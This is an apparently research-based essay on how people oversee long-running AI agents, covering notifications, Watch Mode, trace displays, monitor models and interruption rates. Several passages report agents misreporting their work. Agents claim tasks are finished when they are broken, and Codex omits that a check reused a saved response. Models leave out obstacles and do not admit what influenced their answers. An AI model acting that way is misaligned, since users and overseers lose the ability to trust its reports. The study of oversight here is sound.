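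The figure of 1 in 11 comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. They were also checking finished code, and people watching a live run may behave differently.

The evidence on competing work is more limited. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show which caused which. Chang and colleagues gave every participant arithmetic to do alongside the agent, so their experiment has no comparison group that only watched the agent.

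None of these experiments varied how long the agent ran or how many agents ran at once, so the claim that attention falls over a twenty-minute run is an inference from older research on other machines, though probably a fairly safe one.

### Deep research and general-purpose agents

Pu and colleagues explicitly distinguish deep research from the waits they were interested in, because deep research tools invite the user to leave. Some of their interviewees used these tools, but they don't separate deep research from other tools in their findings on watching and switching.

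There is slightly more evidence about general-purpose agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study of Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser. Eight participants wanted to leave it running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. In one task, the agent assumed that the user was not a Washington resident. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the time. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong result.

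As in the Congo case, the agent made an assumption about the user and carried on. Whether a user notices such an assumption can depend a lot on whether they happen to be looking at the right moment. But this case doesn't measure how much people watched, since some of the others may have been looking at the screen and still missed the assumption.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 first-time users of Manus and of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. Each task lasted up to 20 minutes, closer to the length of a deep-research run. However, participants were on a recorded video call with a researcher, so they had little opportunity to leave the agent unattended. Participants often complained that Manus's log grew much faster than anyone could follow. One wondered whether the agent would finish sooner without the log, and wanted the option to turn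 it off. Users found Operator slow, but some said the speed would matter less if it could run in the background while they did other things.

None of these studies measured how often people open the side panel in Gemini, scroll through the searches in Kimi or return to ChatGPT mid-run, and the companies do not appear to have published such figures. The most plausible guess is that users leave most deep-research runs unattended for most of their length, perhaps after a look in the first minute. Participants in the spreadsheet experiment switched tasks about once every 40 seconds. At that rate, someone waiting twenty minutes for a report would switch about 30 times, which few people are likely to do when they have been told they can leave.

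In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four requirements for effective oversight, which are sufficient observation, knowledge of the system, control over it and timely intervention. They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility with users for all four. These companies could at least publish how often users have the page open during a run. Such data would miss users who check on their phones and wouldn't show whether anyone was reading the open page, but it would cover far more people than the 16 in the experiment and runs much longer than 76 seconds.

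## What notifications change

Users who leave a run unattended depend on a notification to bring them back. In the Congo case, the user goes for coffee and gets a message twenty minutes later, when the agent has already finished researching the wrong country. Only an earlier alert could have saved the run, and whether the user gets one depends on which events trigger notifications.

### What sets off an alert

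An agent product can alert the user when the agent finishes, needs an answer or approval, or is failing, or when the run exceeds a time or spending limit. The table shows what the products' documentation and outside guides describe. A dash means they don't mention that kind of alert.

| Product | Finished | Needs an answer or approval | Failing | Over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi and Gemini deep research | Yes | — | — | — |
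| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Codex, command-line version | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| ChatGPT Work with cloud browser | — | Request in the chat | Asks the user to take over | — |
| Chrome auto browse | Yes | Yes | May hand back control | Daily number of tasks only |

In April 2026, Codex sent alerts only when the agent finished a turn or needed permission to use a tool (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Agent Notifications*). Anthropic lists more kinds of alert for Claude Code, but the additional ones concern signing in and filling in forms.

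Alerts about failure are rarer. If ChatGPT gets stuck in its cloud browser, it asks the user to take over. Chrome's auto browse, which lets Google's Gemini carry out tasks in the user's browser, has a second model that checks the agent's actions. If that model keeps rejecting them, the agent can return control to the user, according to Google. Neither safeguard would help in the Congo case, because every search for mobile money in Kinshasa returns good results and nothing fails.

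No product in the table has a documented alert for a single run that is taking too long or costing too much. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* mentions a notice for users who reach their limit, but that limit is on the number of tasks per day (20 on one plan and 200 on another). OpenAI says users of ChatGPT Work can decide when it should check in, so they could ask for an update after five minutes instead of setting their own timer, though it is unclear how reliably the agent would comply.

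### Why the completion notification comes too late

The problem with relying on a completion notification takes only three steps to explain:

1. Cancelling can save only the part of the run that is still to come. In a twenty-minute run, stopping after one minute saves nineteen minutes, and stopping after fifteen saves five.
2. A completion notification lets the user leave, because they no longer need to check whether the agent has finished. Anthropic recommends desktop notifications for Claude Code for exactly this reason.
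3. A user who stays away until the notification comes back at minute twenty, when there is nothing left to save.

A completion notification can therefore lead to pushback, but not to cancellation. It might even reduce cancellations, because users no longer have to look at the screen to see whether the agent is done. Someone who does look may happen to notice the word "Kinshasa". This is a guess, since no experiment appears to have compared the same long runs with and without notifications.

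The argument that notifications arrive too late to lead to cancellation is weaker for work that takes several turns. Claude Code and Codex notify the user at the end of each turn, so a developer who has split a large job into five parts can abandon the remaining four after the first.

A notification that a task is complete can also be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome may confirm that a task is done when it isn't. A user who trusts the notification may not open the result until they need it, and only then discover the problem.

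A more informative notification could help a little. According to the forum thread *Feature request*, Codex can run a user's script after every completed turn and pass it the agent's last message, which the script can forward to Slack or a phone. If that message mentions Kinshasa, the user can spot the mistake without opening the report, though the message is still the agent's own account of its work.

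### Alerts that arrive in time

A request for approval comes during the run, so the user can still cancel. Because it also pauses the work, the agent usually does no further damage while the user thinks.

OpenAI's tests suggest that asking users for confirmation can prevent a lot of harm. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first tried its browser agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The agent made 13 errors, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then had the agent ask for confirmation before actions like sending an email or buying something, and reports that this cut the risk by about 90%.

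In a separate test, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This is so close to the 90% figure that the 90% may be based on the assumption that users catch the mistake whenever the agent asks. That assumption would be optimistic, because many developers approve actions without close review.

Approval requests also depend on how risky the action is, and an agent can go badly wrong without doing anything risky. A deep-research tool doesn't ask for confirmation before reading a web page about Kinshasa. ChatGPT's cloud browser does ask by default before it opens a new website, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms. It might ask the user to approve an address ending in .cd (Democratic Republic of the Congo) instead of .cg (Republic of the Congo), which would be a subtle clue that the agent was researching the wrong country.

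In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The Congo user needs an alert about ambiguous instructions.

Preferences also seem to follow experience. Among developers who had intervened because an agent was using too much time or budget, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations. Only 20% of the others did. There were similar but smaller gaps for other problems:

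- Developers who had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task more often wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions (66% against 40%).
- Those who had intervened because it changed more than they had requested more often wanted to hear when it departed from the plan (59% against 34%).

These comparisons are exploratory. Developers chose their answers from lists, and someone who ticks many boxes on one list may well tick many on the next. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found a significant link in only 14 of the 70 pairs of answers they tested, so this tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

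Some users therefore do seem to want a limit alert, but they are mostly people who have already had the problem, which seems like a good reason to offer it as a setting instead of switching it on for everyone. Hitting a limit is not unusual, since 39% of the developers reported reaching a usage limit before a task was complete. But a limit alert would mostly catch agents that are going in circles. It would probably miss an agent that misunderstood the task, such as one researching the wrong Congo, because that work takes no longer than the correct research.

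Sidecar, the side chat that Pu and colleagues tested, provides the best evidence that a message during the run can make people step in. It listed decisions the agent had made without instructions from the user, such as which formula to use for the number of dishes at a potluck. For the Congo report, an entry might read "Interpreted Congo as the Democratic Republic of the Congo".

Six of the 16 participants noticed unwanted decisions this way while the agent was still working. One interrupted the agent because of a flagged deviation and said such flags could help users "terminate the task early" and save tokens. These are only a few people, and Sidecar's entries were small pieces of text on a page the user already had open, so they would not have alerted someone who had stepped away.

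Even a well-timed alert is of little use for cancelling a task if the user then presses the wrong button. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use Chrome's auto browse, has two stop buttons. The one in the browser's side panel stops the web browsing, but Gemini may then try to continue the task with another browser or tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

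### What an alert costs

An agent's alerts usually arrive while the user is doing something else, so sending one every minute would be disruptive. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on software architecture or security.

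They propose a rule for when an agent should interrupt, based on a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. For each thing the agent could do (notify the user, ask a question, draft something or stay silent), it estimates how useful the outcome would be and subtracts the cost of interrupting the user at that moment:

Value of an action = expected usefulness to the user − cost of the interruption

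The agent then picks the action with the highest value, and stays silent if none of the others is worth the interruption.

Suppose again that one report in ten covers the wrong country, and that each alert disrupts the user's concentration for ten minutes. If the agent sends an alert one minute into every run, the user loses 100 minutes over ten reports to save at most nineteen minutes of the agent's time. If it sends an alert only for the wrong report, the user loses ten minutes for the same saving. Whether an alert is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how well the software distinguishes bad runs from good ones.

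This arithmetic makes alerts look a bit worse than they are. Someone waiting for coffee loses much less than ten minutes to an alert, and a report on the wrong country can waste far more than twenty minutes if the user relies on it. But both points support the rule, which considers what the user is doing and how much is at stake. As of May 2026, Bui and Evangelopoulos found no public documentation that any of five widely used coding agents calculated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as a deliberate choice.

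Users can also pay less attention to alerts as they see more of them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing this effect for warnings. In their own survey, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22), and the interruptions may not have caused the approvals.

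Without alerts, users interrupt themselves to check on the agent, which can also disrupt their work. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that such self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions from outside. Six of Pu and colleagues' participants described having to break off a side task to return to the agent if it stalled or needed input. One said that "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere". Pu and colleagues conclude that people who leave a running agent have two things to monitor at once, because the agent may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment.

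A dependable alert should relieve some of this vigilance, since silence would mean that the agent was still working. Current alerts aren't quite that dependable. On a Mac, the notification command that Anthropic suggests fails silently if the user hasn't given it permission to send notifications. One Codex user complained, in the forum post *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, that approval requests were easy to miss and left the task blocked. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises users whose task has stopped responding to check whether it is waiting for approval. Twenty minutes of silence may therefore mean that the agent is still working or that it stopped after two minutes to ask a question.

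### Watch Mode

In January 2025, OpenAI introduced *Watch Mode* with Operator. On some websites, this mode stopped OpenAI's agents from working if the user left, whereas notifications call the user back when something happens. On an email site, for example, Operator paused when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. It then displayed a warning that the site handled sensitive data, with the choices "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

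ChatGPT agent kept Watch Mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the feature came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* described a similar safeguard in the company's Atlas web browser, where the agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching.

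Normally a run continues unless the user steps in, so a user who is away stops none of the agent's mistakes. Watch Mode let the run continue only while the user was present. This was a much stronger safeguard than a notification, which the user may not see.

But Watch Mode ensured only that users were present, not that they understood what the agent was doing. A person could keep the page open and move the mouse now and then while listening to a podcast. Even someone who watched carefully might not notice that the agent was about to email the wrong person. Watch Mode also removed much of the benefit of delegating, since the user had to stay with the agent until it finished. That may be reasonable for a bank transfer, but it wouldn't be for a twenty-minute report, and Watch Mode never covered ordinary research anyway.

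No current product appears to keep Watch Mode, which OpenAI had warned in 2025 that it might revisit as it improved its other safeguards. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Neither OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser nor its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions a requirement for the user to be present. The cloud browser can now work in a user's utility account or accounting software while the user is away, between requests for confirmation.

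Google lets users decide whether to monitor Chrome's auto browse. TechSpot reported that they do not need to, because auto browse sends alerts when it finishes or needs permission. On its help page, however, Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". It asks users to be especially watchful when the agent is signed in to financial, legal or medical sites, but does not describe any check on whether they are watching.

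## What users can make out from a trace or live view

A user who follows Google's advice to monitor the agent closely still has to recognise a mistake on the screen. Better displays help people find facts in a trace when they already know what to look for. There is much less evidence that better displays help people notice a mistake nobody has pointed out, and some displays make users more confident without making them more accurate.

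### One wrong line in twenty

"Kinshasa" is an easy clue for anyone who knows the two capitals. Many mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the user has learned from the first attempt and now asks what share of adults in the *Republic* of the Congo use mobile money. The agent gets the country right this time, and its trace looks like this:

1. Read request, write plan
2. Search: mobile money Republic of the Congo
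3. Open: telecoms industry report
4. Search: mobile money operators Brazzaville
5. Open: MTN Congo website
6. Open: Airtel Congo website
7. Search: mobile money fees Brazzaville
8. Open: table of fees
9. Search: mobile money rules Central Africa
10. Open: regional central bank website
11. Download: mobile money accounts, Republic of the Congo
12. Download: adult population, all countries
13. Filter: country = COD, latest year
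14. Calculate: accounts per adult
15. Draw chart
16. Search: mobile money rural areas Congo
17. Open: news article
18. Write first draft
19. Check citations
20. Write final report

Line 13 mistakenly uses COD, the standard code for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, instead of COG, the code for the Republic of the Congo. The agent divides the number of accounts in the Republic by the number of adults in the Democratic Republic, which has more than fifteen times as many people. Mobile money use will therefore appear in the report as less than a tenth of its true level.

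To catch this, a reader has to know what COD stands for, and it looks very much like an ordinary abbreviation of "Congo". They also have to realise that the calculation in line 14 depends on the filter, and still be reading closely after twelve lines without an error. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on agents' own summaries, describes a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. If the agent takes a step every minute, line 13 appears in the thirteenth minute, long after someone who checks only the start of a run has left.

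Small changes to the display could make this mistake much easier or harder to spot. If line 13 included the result, a figure of over 50 million adults would look odd to anyone who knows that the Republic of the Congo has only about 6 million people. If the display instead merged lines 12 and 13 into "Collected population data", users could no longer see the mistake. A live view might show the agent picking "Congo, Dem. Rep." from a menu, which is clearer than a code, but the name would perhaps be visible for only a second.

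*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found in three user studies that participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. The paper notes that summarizing groups of steps shortens the list but can hide the errors.

People who use agents for research describe similar mistakes. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers for *Atlas*, all of whom had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found a result suspicious only because they knew the field well, and then discovered that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated the entire experiment.

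### Looking things up in a finished trace

A well-organised display can make a trace much quicker to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a program that shows several agents at once, each at its own desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens a feed of that agent's reasoning and tool calls, along with a timeline, the commands it ran and the files it produced.

Eight participants answered questions about two finished traces, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard for the same type of agent. The agent had trained a medical image classifier in one trace and worked on a prompt for answering medical questions in the other. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also found AgentGUI less mentally demanding and less frustrating.

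With so few participants, one person's score can change the average a lot. One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

A bigger limitation is that each question specified what participants should look up, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. For the invented trace, the equivalent question would be "Which country code did the agent use for the population data?" Many people could answer this in a few seconds, and being asked would probably make them suspicious, but nobody asks users such questions while they watch a live run.

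Speed is also still a problem. Each trace had 14 or 15 questions, so at 90 seconds per question, answering them all took about 22 minutes, which is longer than many deep-research runs. Zhao and colleagues didn't test people steering live agents, which they leave to future work, so their results don't show whether AgentGUI would lead anyone to stop a bad run sooner.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also tested a redesigned display meant to help people find errors. It made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong. The setting was slightly artificial, since participants had a browser and many did the task themselves to check the agent's answer. But if the effect holds elsewhere, a clear, well-designed trace could make a user more certain that a bad run is going well.

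### Cards that list the agent's choices

Sidecar, the side chat for people waiting on an agent, spares users some of this reading. While the agent runs, a second model reads the trace and makes a card for each choice that the user's request left open. Pu and colleagues call these decision cards. Clicking on one opens an explanation with the evidence, such as a piece of the agent's code. Other cards suggest ideas to explore next.

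Decision cards are less suited to the mistake in line 13 than to the original mix-up between the two Congos. In line 13, the agent used the wrong code even though the request named the right country, so a model looking for open choices might miss it.

In the experiment with 16 people, Sidecar displayed 112 suggestions, of which 54 were decisions and 58 were ideas. Participants opened 45 of them. Pu and colleagues don't say how many of those 45 were decisions, and participants could also read the one-line version of a suggestion without opening it.

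One of the six participants who discovered unwanted decisions mid-run was making a browser game. This participant saw in Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else, and intervened. In the task without Sidecar, the same participant only understood what the agent was doing after seeing the interface it had built.

One participant interrupted the agent over a flagged decision, but the paper gives no count of cancelled runs. Participants probably didn't cancel many. Cancelling would have cut a wait short, and the median logged wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without it, which was not a significant difference. Participants seem to have used Sidecar mostly to prepare their next message to the agent.

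Participants' ratings are also less encouraging than the six success stories. They rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at a median of 5 out of 7 with Sidecar and 4.5 without it. The median ratings for noticing choices they hadn't asked for were 6 with Sidecar and 5 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement.

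Mental demand clearly increased, because participants had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. One felt they were deciding "the smaller things at the same time as the big things". A designer who didn't write code saw cards about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent, and would have preferred to hear about spacing and fonts. Users still need to know enough to judge a decision when a card shows it to them.

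Another approach is to let users check each step as the agent completes it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent that shows the formula and data range behind each step. Users can question or correct a step, and Pista then redoes any later steps that depend on it. Sabouri and colleagues report that, in an evaluation with 16 people, users detected errors that a review at the end would have missed. The result is promising, but a long run is attractive because it frees users to do something else, and these participants gave up much of that freedom by taking part in the work as it happened.

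### Reconstructing a run after coming back

Atlas is for people who were away while an agent was running. It draws the finished run as a tree that starts from the user's research goal, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Clicking a step shows what the agent did, why, and which papers or experiments resulted.

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each supplied two research goals of their own. An agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, such as papers it had found, hypotheses and experiments. Participants then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace, which had a chat window beside a file viewer.

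All 14 participants preferred Atlas to the standard workspace for understanding what the agent had decided and why, giving it a median rating of 6.0 against 3.8. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas (8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale), although three found it easier to keep their place in the standard workspace.

The standard workspace contained the same information about rejected and postponed directions, but participants often failed to find it because it was buried in a long account of the run. Arranging the information differently seems to have made the difference, so adding more detail to the trace might not have helped.

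But these ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the run, and nobody checked whether they understood it correctly. The redesigned display that made people more confident when they were wrong is a reason to be careful with such ratings. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether Atlas makes people better at verifying the agent's work.

Atlas also can't save any of the 84 minutes, because users open it after the run is over, but it might affect the next run. Every person in the earlier interviews delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant. Some participants in the experiment wanted to step in before the agent committed to a course of action, and one asked for checkpoints before important decisions.

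### Using another model to read the trace

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that current AI models are fairly poor at reading another agent's trace for people who can't keep up with it and alerting them when something needs their attention. They tested eight models on a set of tasks called AgentMonBench.

The most relevant part of the test uses 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. In each one, the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The researchers cut off the record just before the objection and asked each model to name the decision the user most needed to confirm. For example, an agent tidying up after a session might delete saved data the user wanted to keep.

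Models received full marks for naming the right decision and half marks for a partial answer. With the original trace, their average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1. Sorting the trace into requests, actions and reported results beforehand helped most of them, but the best score was still only 0.52. The scores were this low even though the models had been told that every session contained a decision worth raising.

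The researchers examined the failures of three models that read the sorted version. In every case, the model had the relevant part of the trace but failed to recognise that it mattered. A person who reads "COD" without recognising its importance makes much the same mistake.

These three models did worse on longer sessions. Working from the original trace, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, on average, but in 42% of the longest third.

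In practice, a monitor also has to stay quiet when nothing is wrong. The researchers gave the three models 50 coding sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one:

| Model | Version of the trace | Raised the alarm when it should | Raised the alarm when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sorted | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
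| Kimi K3 | Sorted | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Sorted | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised the alarm almost every time, which makes its alarms nearly useless. GLM-5.3 with the sorted trace did best at telling the two groups apart. But if one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, then in 100 sessions it would catch about five of the ten and raise about 14 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its alerts would be justified, and users would probably soon start to ignore them.

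These results may understate what a monitor can do now. Six of the eight models ran with reasoning off and the other two with it set to low, and the test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Monitors that reason at length would probably do better, though they would cost more to run on every trace.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. For another part of AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour but still passed all the existing tests. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The three models whose failures the researchers examined failed to locate between 111 and 243 of the 500 changes, depending on the model and on which of two other models judged the answers. A progress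 display can therefore correctly report that every test passed even when the code has a serious problem.

Simpler checks may work better. AgentGUI has an automated manager that compares an agent's output with the task and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In an experiment with small models, one such check raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% in the best case. However, the scoring measured only whether the agent had produced 15 required files. The manager also can't end a bad run early, because it checks the output only after the agent has stopped working.

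### How displays can reassure without informing

Visible effort can make people think more highly of a result even if the effort adds nothing, an effect called the *labour illusion*. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) demonstrated it in five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a website that showed it was working while they waited to one that returned identical results instantly.

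An agent researching the wrong one of the two countries named Congo looks as busy as one researching the right one. A user who watches the searches scroll past and the list of websites grow may expect a better report, and so could be less likely to stop a bad run. This is a guess, because Buell and Norton studied how people value a service, not whether they catch its mistakes.

The effect may also be small for AI. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how delivery affects people's judgement of AI answers, cites laboratory research in which the way AI text appeared on screen only slightly changed ratings of its quality. It also notes that in the original labour-illusion experiments, longer waits added no value when the displayed work was the same.

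However, people read meaning into an AI system's pauses. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that participants interpreted slower responses as a sign of deliberation, regardless of their content. Moderate pauses could make answers seem more useful, but longer ones could seem inefficient. These waits were short, such as nine seconds, so the result is weak evidence about a twenty-minute run.

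Reasoning text might seem safer than a spinner or a list of websites, because users can check the reasoning. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people, who solved ten logic problems like those in the entrance exam for American law schools. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning before the answer, and some saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer.

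Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their performance. Long reasoning text can impair performance and make people bad at judging how well they have done, according to Pu and colleagues, who cite the study.

A logic problem is quite different from an agent run. The full reasoning also came before the answer, while the summary came with it, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of timing. Still, more trust without better judgement is a problem for someone deciding whether to stop an agent. *Watching AI Think* (2026) also found that visible "thinking" affected people's trust in a chatbot they consulted about their habits and feelings.

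Long reasoning may be hard to use partly because its main purpose is to help the model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text. The long text from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding to read. They found summaries easier to follow, but a summary can leave out the one detail that matters, as line 13 shows.

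Users may not notice that they have stopped checking properly. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants could describe times when they had overseen an AI less carefully, but did not necessarily notice these lapses at the time.

### What agents leave out of their accounts

In the examples so far, a careful and knowledgeable enough reader could have found the mistake, but sometimes the agent's account doesn't mention it at all. Six researchers used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but Atlas's more detailed record showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

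Similarly, in a demonstration by Sun and colleagues, Codex reported that its check of a connection to an online service had passed, without explaining that the check could reuse a saved response. In a second run with an added review step, the agent found that the check had reused a saved response and made no live request, and it reported that the connection remained untested. The researchers ran each version only once and picked a problem they already knew about, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how common such omissions are.

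OpenAI has found this kind of omission in its own tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

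If the file of mobile money accounts won't open and the agent substitutes an old figure from a news article without saying so, a user who reads only the status messages has no reason to stop the run. The full trace might still contain the failed download, which is a good reason to keep it available even if few people read it.

The raw record can also omit a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

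Users who are unsure about a step can ask the agent to explain it, but the answer may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up hints into the reasoning of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, so the reasoning text affects what a model does and is worth reading. But when the researchers asked about the hints directly, the models systematically failed to acknowledge their influence. A user who wonders about line 13 would do better to check which country is in the population file than to ask the agent.

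## How often users stop running agents, and why

The best records of how users intervene come from coding agents. Users interrupt roughly 5 to 9% of turns, mostly to redirect the agent rather than end the run. Most coding turns take less than a minute, so these figures are weak evidence about a twenty-minute run. There appears to be no published cancellation rate for deep research or general-purpose agents.

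### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

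The people who trust the agent most also interrupt it most. Anthropic explains this by how they supervise it. A new user who approves every command can reject a bad one before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

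If that is right, progress displays matter more as users gain experience, because users who no longer approve each step need another way to learn about problems. But Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings also require approval for every action, which steers new users towards supervising that way.

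These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with hundreds of sessions by February was using Claude Code very heavily. Such heavy users may have interrupted more from the start.

Users can also interrupt less often because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching less closely, but they probably also had less to correct.

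### What makes people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table lists the five most common. The last two columns are a judgement about what each reason implies, not part of Anthropic's data.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Could a progress display have prompted it? | Is it a cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often | Rarely |
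| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Yes, though a clock may be enough | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Yes, if it showed partial results | Yes |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | Yes, if it showed how far the work had got | Usually |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Sometimes | Rarely |

A correction such as "Brazzaville, not Kinshasa" would belong in the first row. A display probably prompted many of these corrections, but users can also remember a missing detail just after they press Enter, without looking at the agent's work. Either way, they usually want the agent to continue, since they would have little reason to correct an agent they were about to abandon.

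The second row combines complaints that the agent is slow or stuck with complaints that it is doing too much. A user can notice a slow or stuck agent just from the elapsed time and an unchanging screen, but has to see what the agent is doing to decide that it is doing too much. Some of these users presumably gave up on the run and others asked for something simpler, but Anthropic doesn't separate them.

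The clearest cancellations are in the third row, and they can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. Someone who asks an agent to find and fix a bug might see the cause in the trace and decide to fix it by hand. A user who only wants to know which companies offer mobile money in the Republic of the Congo might find the names in the trace after three minutes and not need the full report. A progress display can therefore lead to a sensible cancellation by showing the answer early, as well as by exposing a mistake.

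Cancellations make up 14% of interruptions if only the third and fourth rows count, and 31% if every case of slow or excessive work is added. Since users interrupt 5 to 9% of turns, they would be cancelling about 1 to 3% of turns. This estimate is very rough, partly because the five reasons cover only 68% of interruptions and the rest could include many more cancellations.

The classification is also uncertain because Claude inferred each reason from the surrounding session. Anthropic's researchers then merged some similar groups and edited their names, but for privacy reasons they could not read the underlying conversations to check the results. The reason is fairly obvious when a user presses Escape and types "no, use the other file", but if the user just leaves, the label is a guess about whether they had enough help, lost patience or stopped for an unrelated reason.

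### Objections during a turn and after it

In Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%. If every interruption counts as an objection, about one objection in eleven comes while the agent is running.

This may be because turns are short, rather than because progress displays hardly ever help users catch a mistake in time. The median turn in these sessions lasts only about 20 seconds, and nine in ten are over within a minute and a half. To interrupt a typical turn, a user would have to notice the problem, understand it and press a key within 20 seconds. Letting the agent finish and then complaining is often easier and wastes very little time.

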